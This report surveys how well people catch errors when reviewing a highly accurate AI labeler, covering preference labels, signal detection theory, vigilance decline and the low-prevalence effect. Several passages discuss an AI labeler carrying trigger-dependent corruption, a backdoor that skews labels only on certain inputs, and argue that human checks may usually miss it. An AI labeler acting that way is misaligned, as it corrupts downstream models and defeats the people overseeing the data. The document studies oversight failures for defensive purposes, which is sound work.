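# Vigilance decline and complacency when people review a highly accurate AI labeler

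## What it means to check an AI labeler's work

An AI labeler is a model that assigns labels, scores or preferences to data that developers use to train or evaluate another model. People supplied all the feedback for the first language models trained on feedback. Models now supply a large share of it, and people check some of what those models produce. A reviewer is a person who does this checking and can accept or correct a label.

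Checking an AI labeler's work resembles watching equipment for rare events, a job psychologists have studied since the Second World War. They have repeatedly found that people doing it miss things they could have caught. It is less clear how far those findings apply to people who read and judge text. The answer matters most when a labeler's mistakes follow a hidden pattern, because a few errors in the same direction can teach a model something its developers never intended.

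### A preference label and what it trains

A common kind of AI label is the preference label, which consists of a prompt, two candidate answers and a choice between them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The prompt is a Reddit post by someone whose newly adopted kittens caught a parasite in the agency's foster home. The owner wants the adoption fee back, although the agency had disclaimed liability for vet bills. Summary 1 mentions the disclaimer, says the kittens were diagnosed with Giardia two days later, and asks how to get the fee refunded. Summary 2 mentions only the parasite and asks about reimbursement.

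The labeler explained its choice before making it. In one run it favored Summary 1 for its coverage. In another run, with more randomness in the sampling, it favored Summary 2, partly because it credited that summary with the Giardia diagnosis, which appears only in Summary 1. A reviewer who sees only the post, the two summaries and the digit "2" has to read all three texts to discover the error.

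Even then the reviewer might hesitate, since Lee and colleagues describe the Giardia detail as a hallucination, which counts against Summary 1. Preference labels are often this hard to settle. Human raters of that dataset agreed with one another an estimated 73–77% of the time, and the best AI labeler matched the human choice 78% of the time. The second figure is slightly inflated because the test kept only items on which the human rater had been confident. Some of the remaining 22% must reflect differences in taste. A workable definition of a wrong label is one that a competent person with enough time and the right tools would overturn.

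Labels like these usually train a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. Write *x* for the prompt, *y*₁ for the chosen answer, *y*₂ for the rejected one and *r* for the score. Training then reduces the quantity

−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) ),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin. A wrong label swaps the two answers, so the same training step raises the score of the worse answer. In the next stage the policy, meaning the model that developers actually want to improve, writes answers, and reinforcement learning shifts it toward answers that the reward model scores highly. One swapped label among thousands hardly matters. A few hundred swapped labels that share a feature may be enough for the reward model to learn the feature.

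Developers can also skip the reward model. In the direct version that Lee and colleagues tested, the labeler rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and the rating is the reward. There is no finished dataset to inspect before training, so a reviewer can only look at a log of scores that have already been used to train the policy.

### How developers use AI labels and human checks

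The method dates from December 2022, when in *Constitutional AI* Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model pick the less harmful of two answers according to a short list of written principles. They trained a preference model on those picks and on human labels for helpfulness, and used the preference model as the reward. In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback and found that people liked the summaries from each equally well. They estimated that labeling cost $0.06 per item with AI and $0.67 with humans.

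The price gap has widened since. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about a dollar or more, and that of one AI preference at less than a cent. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method but adds that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some pipelines send the hard items to people and the rest to a model. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude ranks possible responses, and that the company can use these rankings to train later versions.

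*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the role of people in unusual detail. The team started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People verified a small "gold" set under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and run the code in programming answers. Models then labeled more pairs, using similar gold examples as context. This stage took eight rounds and yielded about a million pairs. The next stage extended the method to tens of millions of pairs without human annotation.

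The small human share made a large difference. In a test of a single round, filtering the data with models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on what annotators had to work with. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, those who also had written guidance for each item added 1.1, and those with the full protocol and its tools added 3.2. These figures measure the benefit to training, not the share of wrong labels that people caught, and stronger labelers than those of 2025 might narrow the gap. Still, the figures suggest that "a human checked it" can describe very different amounts of checking.

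Some newer pipelines use other models to do the checking. A labeler can score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and the score is then used directly as the reward. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different AI judges and found that the choice of judge alone changed the results substantially. Their remedy combines several judges and discards answers on which the judges disagree strongly. It beat each judge used alone on both of their benchmarks, but it offers no obvious protection against a mistake that all the judges share.

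Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. People make scattered mistakes that tend to cancel out over a large dataset, whereas a model makes fewer mistakes but repeats them. Reviewing AI labels therefore means looking for uncommon, systematic errors, which is a different task from correcting careless mistakes by human annotators.

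### Approving a stream and auditing a sample

In stream approval, a reviewer sees each of the AI's labels in turn, and each label goes into the dataset unless the reviewer objects. Medicine is moving toward this arrangement. In *Understanding the AI Wave*, a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Biro and Salvador (2025) describe clinicians who once wrote notes and made diagnoses themselves and now accept, reject or revise an AI tool's drafts. They call the clinician an "AI reviewer" and "the final filter".

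In a sample audit, a team has people judge a random subset of the labels and uses the result to decide whether to trust the whole batch. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) describes a similar check, though its sample was balanced across models and languages rather than purely random. The researchers labeled 540 items by hand to tune an AI judge and another 108 to test it, without seeing the judge's initial scores. The comparison showed that two AI judges rated fluency more harshly than the people did, by 0.50 and 0.72 points, and that the gap varied with the language, which no one could have detected from a single label.

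Cost pushes large projects toward audits. A reviewer who reads the prompt and both answers does most of the work of labeling from scratch, so at Lambert's lower figure of a dollar an item, approving 26 million pairs would cost around $26 million. Stream approval gives reviewers a chance to catch every wrong label, but it requires long, repetitive sessions in which the machine has always answered first. An audit can be short and can hide the machine's answer, but the reviewer never sees most of the wrong labels, and the audit may fail because its sample happens to contain none of them.

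### Seeing less and objecting less

A reviewer can reject a wrong label (a hit) or accept it (a miss), and can reject a correct label (a false alarm) or accept it. The hit rate is the share of wrong labels shown to the reviewer that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct labels shown to the reviewer that the reviewer rejects.

Signal detection theory separates two influences on these rates. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* briefly describes the standard model, in which each item produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. For a reviewer checking labels, this is evidence that the label is wrong. The amount varies from item to item, following one bell curve for correct labels and another, with a higher average, for wrong labels. The curves overlap, so some correct labels look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer objects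 whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong labels from right ones, whatever the readiness to object. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive *c* is conservative, meaning that the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate, and *z* for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve,

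d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Rearranged, these give *z*(*H*) = d′/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −d′/2 − *c*. For a reviewer with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion, *c* = 0, the two values are 1 and −1, which correspond to a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant to object, so that *c* = 1, the values become 0 and −2, and the rates fall to 50% and 2.3%. The reviewer now misses about three times as many errors (50% instead of 16%), even though their ability to tell right from wrong labels is unchanged.

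| Reviewer | d′ | *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Same sensitivity, more reluctant to object | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Lower sensitivity, same false-alarm rate as the neutral reviewer | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |

The reviewer in the last row also has a 50% hit rate, but for a different reason. This reviewer objects to correct labels as often as the neutral one does, but wrong labels stand out less, so fewer of them cross the threshold for an objection. (The criterion is 0.5 because it is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which has moved closer to the correct labels. The threshold has not moved relative to them.) The false-alarm rate is therefore needed to tell whether a reviewer whose hits dropped from 84% to 50% has become less able to spot wrong labels or less willing to object.

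Better tools or more time might help a reviewer who notices too little. A reviewer who is too reluctant to object may instead need different instructions, or a supervisor who minds false alarms less. In a batch of 1,000 labels with 10 wrong ones, the neutral reviewer would catch about 8 errors and dispute 157 correct labels. The reluctant one would catch 5 errors and dispute about 23 correct labels, so whoever has to settle the disputes may well prefer the reluctant reviewer.

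In this model, "seeing" is a loose word for reading, since the text of a label is legible and the difficulty lies in judging it. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* similarly treats d′ as a measure of certainty, because everything in its tests was easy to make out. Calculating either rate also requires knowing the right answers. Ordinary review records only the objections, so its records don't distinguish a missed error from a correct label that the reviewer accepted.

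### Three causes and the argument they support

Research on human monitoring points to three main causes of missed errors. People get worse at detecting errors the longer they work on a task (the vigilance decrement). They miss a larger share of errors when few of the items they review are wrong (the low-prevalence effect). They also check a machine with a good record less than they should, and so miss its failures (automation complacency).

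Guidance for practitioners sometimes fails to separate the effects of a reliable machine, rare errors and the passage of time. The AHRQ brief, which carries a disclaimer that it is not an official position of the agency, warns in its entry on automation complacency that clinicians may grow less vigilant over time if an AI model rarely errs. It calls this effect "vigilance decrement", a term that belongs only to the decline over time. The mixture is understandable, because someone who spends an afternoon checking a labeler that is right 99.9% of the time faces all three conditions together. Still, the causes need separate evidence and possibly separate remedies, since a rest break, for instance, does not make errors more common.

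All three bear on the worry that an AI labeler has trigger-dependent corruption, which means wrong labels that appear only when an input contains a particular feature, while the labeler treats other inputs normally. For example, a labeler might rank summaries fairly except when the post names a certain company, and then favor whichever summary flatters that company. An honest error is a mistake the labeler makes for ordinary reasons, unrelated to any trigger.

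The case for pessimism about human checks is easy to state, but each step could fail. The findings about monitoring may not transfer to reading and judging labels. Their effects may overlap, in which case adding them up would exaggerate the problem. And "usually" in the conclusion is a claim about quantity, which the premises support only if the effects are large enough. The argument runs as follows:

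1. A reviewer's detection of wrong labels falls with time on the task.
2. It falls as wrong labels become rarer.
3. It falls as the labeler becomes more reliable.
4. Trigger-dependent corruption is rare and sits inside a reliable record.
5. Therefore, human checks will usually miss it.

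## Why detection falls as a session goes on

The argument's first premise is that reviewers detect fewer wrong labels as a session goes on. The evidence is the vigilance decrement, which psychologists have reproduced in hundreds of laboratory studies, mostly using flashes, tones or small shapes rather than text. Whether the premise holds for labels therefore depends on what causes the decrement and how large it is.

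### What counts as a decrement

The vigilance decrement is a drop in the share of signals a person detects from early to late in one continuous session, while the signals stay equally frequent and equally hard to detect. For a reviewer, the signals are wrong labels. If the errors in the second hour are subtler than those in the first, catching a smaller share of them is not a vigilance decrement.

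The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance over time, which makes it different from tiredness, a state of the person. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical events. They distinguish it from arousal, the general physiological state of being awake and reactive, which supports vigilance. A tired reviewer may miss errors from the first minute without getting worse, while a rested one may start missing more within five minutes.

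Boredom may contribute to the decrement, but people also find monitoring mentally demanding. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked participants to rate the mental effort of a 12-minute session in which they only looked at numbers and sometimes pressed a key. The average rating was 80 out of 100.

### Mackworth's clock

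During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to stay alert, but the longer they watched, the more often they missed blips on their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research for tank crews.

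Mackworth built a simplified radar display, the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved around a blank white face in small jumps, one a second. A full revolution took 100 jumps, according to *Sustained attention under thermal stress* (Hancock, 1986). Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and participants had to report it. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in 100.

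Participants watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hour periods separated by a half-hour rest. Detection dropped sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, except in the group that rested, where it recovered completely. The National Academies review reports an initial drop of about 10 percent and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours.

Mackworth also tried giving people something else to attend to. One group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. The waiting lowered their performance overall, but when the call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Another group also watched an aircraft on a second display, and the experimenters told them to be on high alert and expect more signals once it entered a "danger zone". The aircraft entered the zone after an hour, but their detection did not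 improve.

Later accounts interpret the telephone call differently. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, describes it as an interruption that restored detection. It reports that feedback on performance also helped, but urging people to be especially attentive did not. In Shalev's account, the call itself urged people to be attentive. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ringing from that of the message, so it doesn't show that encouragement is useless, though it does suggest that a warning given in advance achieves little. For a reviewer, the nearest equivalent to such a warning might be a morning briefing that the afternoon's batch deserves special care.

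The National Academies review reports that in later experiments the decline was usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into a session, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. The size of the decline varies. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from near 85% to about 75%. In another, it fell from around 67% to slightly above 50% over two hours, and in the third, from around 72% to slightly above 50% over 80 minutes.

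These people's hit rate fell by 10 to 20 percentage points over the session, but they were already missing 15% to 33% of the signals at the start. Teichner (1972) examined 37 studies with simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people could detect the signals before the watch began, along with features such as the type of signal. A reviewer's starting hit rate may therefore matter more than how far it falls.

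### Four ways to detect less

A reviewer who catches fewer wrong labels in the second hour than in the first may have lower sensitivity or a more conservative criterion. Attention can also lapse, and during a lapse the reviewer's response doesn't depend on the label. Researchers treat any response made during a lapse as a guess. People who have learned that signals are infrequent guess "yes" less often, so detection can fall even if lapses become no more common.

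Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about how much each cause contributes. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in detection to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in people watching a continuously moving clock hand that sometimes paused. In 1977 Swets reported that the criterion almost always became stricter, while sensitivity usually held steady. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by around 20%. In 1979 Parasuraman narrowed the conditions for such a fall to tasks in which items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

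In 1995, See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. They found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority, by 0.73 standardized units on average, and concluded that people lose sensitivity on a much wider range of tasks than earlier reviewers had believed.

Part of this loss may come from how researchers measure it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many common tasks produce too few false alarms to estimate either sensitivity or the criterion reliably. If someone makes almost no false alarms at the start, a stricter criterion can barely reduce them further. Only the hits fall noticeably, so the calculated sensitivity falls too.

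In a 2016 experiment by Thomson and colleagues, whether sensitivity seemed to fall over time depended on which responses the researchers counted. Participants responded whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another, some named creatures without four legs, and these lures appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers counted every response, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, the loss disappeared, although the criterion had still become more conservative.

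Critics objected that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and *The vigilance decrement* partly agrees, calling a complete rejection of sensitivity loss unwarranted. The experiment is still relevant to label review because participants grew more reluctant to respond in a task that depended on the meaning of words.

Lapses can also distort estimates of d′ and *c*. The neutral reviewer from the previous section has d′ = 2, *c* = 0, a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If this reviewer stops paying attention to one label in five and accepts those labels by default, the hit rate falls to 67% and the false-alarm rate to 13%. The standard formulas then give d′ = 1.6 and *c* = 0.35, which looks like poorer judgment and greater caution, even though neither has changed on the labels the reviewer actually reads.

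### How psychometric curves separate the causes

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are two numbers, which is too few to estimate four causes. Researchers can get more information by varying the strength of the signal. A psychometric curve plots the probability of a "yes" response against signal strength, and it usually has an S shape. Gyles and colleagues write it as

P(yes) = (1 − φ) · Φ((*R* − κ) / τ) + φ · π.

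Here *R* is the strength of the displayed evidence, and κ is the cutoff it must exceed. Internal noise, τ, is the random error people add when they take in the evidence, and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The lapse rate, φ, is the share of trials on which attention has lapsed, and the guess rate, π, is the chance of saying "yes" during a lapse.

Each cause changes the curve in a different way. A more conservative cutoff shifts it to the right because people need stronger evidence before they respond. More internal noise lowers sensitivity and makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, so someone who lapses on 10% of trials and never guesses "yes" will report only 90% of even the most obvious signals. If they guess "yes" in half of the lapses, the curve reaches a maximum of 95%, but its bottom rises to 5% because some of the guesses fall on items with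 no signal.

The top of the curve is informative because unclear evidence or a slightly stricter cutoff would rarely make a reviewer miss an obvious error. If the labeler rates an empty answer above a complete one and the reviewer approves, the most likely explanation is that the reviewer wasn't reading.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied the method to 99 young adults doing a visual task. They found evidence of a more conservative criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses in the last block than in the first. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, Román-Caballero and colleagues then reanalyzed data from 553 people, whose task included spotting arrows that were slightly out of line. They report robust changes in the criterion and the lapse rate but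 none in sensitivity. They suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to keep a standard in memory, and that this memory became less exact while their perception stayed the same.

Replications have mostly agreed with the larger study. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a more conservative criterion and only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity. A later preprint, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tried to provoke a loss of sensitivity in 356 people, who judged the distance between two small marks in moving visual noise 40 times a minute. Their criterion became more conservative, and they lapsed more and guessed "yes" less often, but the evidence against a loss of sensitivity was decisive. The researchers also reanalyzed data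 from an earlier study and concluded that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from fitting the wrong model.

The best-supported causes are that reviewers become more reluctant to flag errors and that their attention lapses more often. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell errors from correct labels, may also fall, particularly when they have to remember a standard. A reviewer who applies a long rubric from memory may be at greater risk of this than one who has the rubric on the screen.

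Expectation probably explains some of the reluctance. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported the idea that people overestimate how common signals are at first, then respond less often until their response rate matches the true signal rate. If so, part of the apparent effect of time comes from people adjusting to how rare signals are.

### Depletion and wandering attention

Signal detection theory describes how responses change, but not why attention lapses. In one family of theories, monitoring uses up a limited mental resource that only rest can restore. Supporters note that performance declines faster on harder tasks and that people report stress and fatigue afterwards. In a rival family, the resource stays the same size, but people devote less of it to the task as the session continues, because other thoughts become relatively more attractive and their minds wander. The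 main evidence for this view is that people monitor better when good performance earns a reward.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) used feedback to test the theories against each other in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. If detection falls because a resource is running out, feedback might persuade people to work harder throughout, but it shouldn't stop the decline. If detection falls because people are choosing, more or less deliberately, to attend to other things, feedback might keep their attention on the task.

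In the first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash for 40 milliseconds each, roughly one a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw a zero. The task lasted nine minutes, with a ten-second pause after every block of 90 characters. During the pause, one group saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished, while the control group saw only a countdown. From the first block to the last, d′ fell by 0.60 standardized units in the control group and hardly changed in the feedback group. Some of this difference came from an improvement right after the first feedback message, but from the second block to the last, d′ still fell by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it.

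A second experiment with 99 students lasted 18 minutes and gave a similar result, with falls of 1.09 and 0.40. In a third, 281 students at a different university did the same 18-minute task, and feedback made no difference. These students performed better from the start, and Robison and colleagues proposed differences in cognitive ability as an explanation.

Depletion alone doesn't easily explain why feedback sometimes works, since seeing a percentage on a screen gives reviewers no rest. The third experiment shows that feedback doesn't always work. All three experiments measured sensitivity with d′, so lapses could also account for some of the decline. *The vigilance decrement* predicts that no single theory will explain every case, which seems reasonable given how much the tasks differ. The choice of theory still matters to anyone who runs a review team. If reviewers are depleted, they need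 rest, but if their attention is wandering, feedback, rewards or more interesting work might also help.

### When the task is reading and judgment

Label review differs from clock-watching in ways that should weaken the decrement. A label stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, whereas the double jump of the pointer was over in a moment. *The vigilance decrement* cites Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection doesn't decline when signals don't vanish. Reviewers can also often set their own pace. If their attention drifts for ten seconds, they can go back and reread, but a participant in Mackworth's experiment would have missed ten jumps. However, reviewers who control their pace can also skim, which most laboratory tasks prevent by fixing the pace.

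Slower work should help some reviewers more than others. See and colleagues estimated the loss of sensitivity at speeds from 5 to 60 items a minute. When people compared letters or numbers displayed together, the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest pace and about half a standardized unit at the fastest. When they compared them with a remembered standard, slowing down didn't reduce the predicted loss and may have increased it a little. Choosing between two summaries on one screen resembles the first task, and scoring a single answer against a remembered rubric resembles the second. Neither resemblance is close, because someone reading long answers may judge fewer than five items a minute. The estimates also cover only sensitivity, and the criterion tends to become stricter at slow speeds too.

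Gyles and colleagues designed their number-monitoring study to test judgment rather than eyesight. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers, each representing activity on one server, and had to decide whether the set as a whole indicated an attack. Normal numbers came from a bell curve centered on 490 and malicious ones from one centered on 510, both with a standard deviation of 20, so a single number was weak evidence. Someone who relied on one number could reach a d′ of at most 1, while someone who averaged all four perfectly could reach 2. The digits were easy to read, so errors came mainly from the overlap between the curves and from mistakes in estimating the average.

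The researchers recruited 200 people online and analyzed data from 180 of them. Participants first did a short practice with feedback, in which half the trials were attacks. They then worked for 12 minutes without feedback, with attacks in 20% of the trials. The researchers compared participants' first four minutes with their last four.

Participants reported about three-quarters of the attacks and wrongly reported about 30% of the normal sets, both early and late in the session. The hit rate fell by one percentage point and the false-alarm rate by slightly less, and both changes could be due to chance. In the fitted model, however, lapses rose from 5% to 7% of trials, and the chance of guessing "attack" during a lapse fell from 70% to 56%. Internal noise also decreased, so participants estimated the averages slightly more accurately at the end. The lower noise alone would have raised the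 hit rate by about one point, while the changes in lapses and guesses would have lowered it by about 1.4 points. The evidence that noise decreased was weaker when the researchers compared the two halves of the session instead.

The cutoff did not move either, though it does in most sensory experiments. Gyles and colleagues suggest that participants could easily hold it steady because they had been told in the instructions that normal activity averaged below 500 and malicious activity above it. Labeling guidelines can rarely be this definite. A rule such as "reject any summary that contains a false statement" is nearly as definite, unlike "prefer the more helpful answer."

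The result is encouraging for label review, but twelve minutes is short and 20% is a high prevalence. The researchers also excluded anyone whose d′ fell below 0.25 in any part of the session. They meant to remove people who had misunderstood the task, but the rule could also have removed some who gave up toward the end. Participants who lapsed still guessed "attack" more than half the time, which reduced the effect on hits. A reviewer who lapses while approving a stream of labels would more likely let the label through. Even so, the drop in detection would be modest. For a reviewer who catches 84% of errors while attentive, a rise in lapses from 5% to 7% would lower the overall hit rate from about 80% to 78%.

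| Study | What people judged | Criterion | Sensitivity | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | Visual signals | More conservative | Lower | More frequent |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | Position of an arrow | More conservative | No clear change | More frequent |
| Gyles and colleagues, 2021 | Distance between marks | More conservative | Weak evidence of a loss | More frequent |
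| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | Distance between marks | More conservative | No loss | More frequent |
| Gyles and colleagues, number monitoring | Average of four numbers | No change | Slightly higher | More frequent |

Other experiments with numbers have produced much larger effects, and sometimes opposite ones. Claypoole and colleagues reported in 2019 that the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes of a digit task and the next six. In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when participants had to report pairs that differed by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Loeb and colleagues tried in 1987 to reproduce this improvement on complex tasks and could not. Several other studies have found little or no change.

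Gyles and colleagues attribute some of the confusion to the tasks. Anyone who looks at a 3 and a 4 knows they differ by one, so a wrong answer is probably a slip or a guess rather than a misjudgment of uncertain evidence. Such slips can wrongly register as lost sensitivity in signal detection formulas. Other supposedly cognitive tasks may have tested vision, such as one in which people looked for lowercase letters among distractors at the edge of their view.

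The prevalence of signals may explain more of the decline. Signals made up 20% of trials in the number-monitoring study, 10% or less in the experiments by Warm and colleagues, and 2% or less in those by Claypoole and colleagues, where the drop was largest. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. But errors from a good AI labeler are also rare, so the result from Claypoole and colleagues is still relevant to people reviewing its labels.

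A task's complexity alone doesn't determine whether detection declines. The National Academies review describes experiments in which Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Detection declined little or not at all, though participants missed many signals throughout. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, detection declined on tasks that required deliberate effort but stayed stable on those that hundreds of practice trials had made automatic. Checking whether an answer follows from a long document takes deliberate effort, so practice may not protect reviewers from this decline.

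Shalev gives proofreading as an everyday example, without measuring it: a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence and harder to spot in a long text. A direct test for label review would spread known errors evenly through a long session of text annotation, content moderation, proofreading or code review, let people work at their own pace, and compare their early and late hit rates. The experiments described here did not do that. They make some decline plausible, especially when errors are rare and the standard is vague, but they don't support a particular figure. A reviewer who starts at 85% and loses 10 or 20 points, as in the classic curves, would still catch most wrong labels, so a decline of that size would not by itself make human checks "usually" fail.

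### Breaks, rotation and session length

In Mackworth's experiment, still the best-known result on breaks, half an hour of rest after half an hour of work restored detection completely. Shorter breaks can help too. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, whose participants watched for double jumps on a clock while also responding to flashes of light. They detected fewer jumps and responded more slowly as the session went on, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes made both effects much smaller. In another 1958 experiment, McCormack interrupted people after 40 minutes, and their responses sped up more after a longer interruption.

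A break probably has to last a minimum length of time to help. The control group in the first experiment by Robison and colleagues had a ten-second pause about every minute and a half, and its performance still declined. Ten seconds may be too short, but the tasks were too different to conclude that the minimum is between 10 and 30 seconds.

Feedback is an alternative to rest, though its results are mixed, as described earlier. Its benefits can outlast the session. In a study cited by Robison and colleagues, soldiers who had trained with feedback to detect improvised explosives later outperformed others on a test without feedback, although their detection still declined during the test. Some experiments have also found benefits from false feedback, which suggests that the benefit doesn't always come from the information itself. A review team can give honest feedback only on items whose correct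 labels it already knows.

Rotation is harder to judge. If one reviewer rests while another works, rotation is a way of scheduling breaks, and Mackworth's result applies. If reviewers instead switch to another kind of checking, the theories predict different outcomes. A depleted reviewer would gain little from a new task that draws on the same resource, but one whose mind had wandered might gain from the novelty.

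If most of the decline happens in the first half hour, shortening a session from four hours to two does little, because most of either session comes after the drop. Blocks would have to be shorter than about 30 minutes to avoid much of it. But that figure comes from fast tasks. Mackworth's participants saw 1,800 pointer movements in half an hour, whereas a reviewer who spends a minute on each label sees 30 labels. It is uncertain whether the decline depends on the number of minutes or decisions, and for slow reviewers the answer could change the recommended session length considerably.

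Breaks also add to labor costs. Matching every half hour of review with half an hour of paid rest doubles them, while Jenkins's schedule adds about 10%. For stream approval of millions of labels, even 10% is a large sum. An audit of 300 labels at one a minute takes five hours, and a team can split it into ten half-hour blocks across several people or days without paying for any rest.

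## Why rare errors are missed more often than common ones

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. For a reviewer, the targets are wrong labels, and their prevalence is the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors in a batch of 200 labels, but only 5 of the 10 errors in a batch of 1,000. The reviewer misses fewer errors in the second batch, but the miss rate rises from 20% to 50%.

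People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the argument's second premise, that detection falls as wrong labels become rarer, rests on this effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it is a difference between conditions with different prevalence, and it does not require a long session. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) gave participants only 50 practice images to settle into the habits people adopt when targets are rare.

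People can miss rare targets even when the targets stay in view. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that radiologists and baggage screeners examine images that remain visible until they choose to move on. Labels also stay in view, which should weaken the vigilance decrement but does not protect against the tendency to miss rare errors.

### Tools, tumors and a phone game

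Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated in 2005 that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Volunteers with no screening experience looked for tools in images of overlapping shapes that imitated a cluttered, X-rayed bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar and colleagues (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. False alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests that volunteers required more evidence before reporting a tool when tools were rare.

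Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Half showed a cancer, and half came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The cases were added slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

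The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. Time on task is unlikely to explain the difference, because the laboratory session had fewer misses even though it lasted about three hours.

The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their laboratory readings, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less careful in the laboratory. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The signal detection formulas then give a *c* of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, and a d′ of 1.4 and 1.8. The radiologists seem to have been both more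 reluctant to report a cancer in the clinic and somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue there, though figures pooled across readers are only a rough guide.

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment with a similar result, in which airport screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

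The rarest targets studied come from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players search bags for 78 illegal items. Players spotted the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from the game and found a logarithmic relationship between an item's frequency and its detection. On such a curve, each halving of the frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points, so detection keeps falling as frequency drops below 1%.

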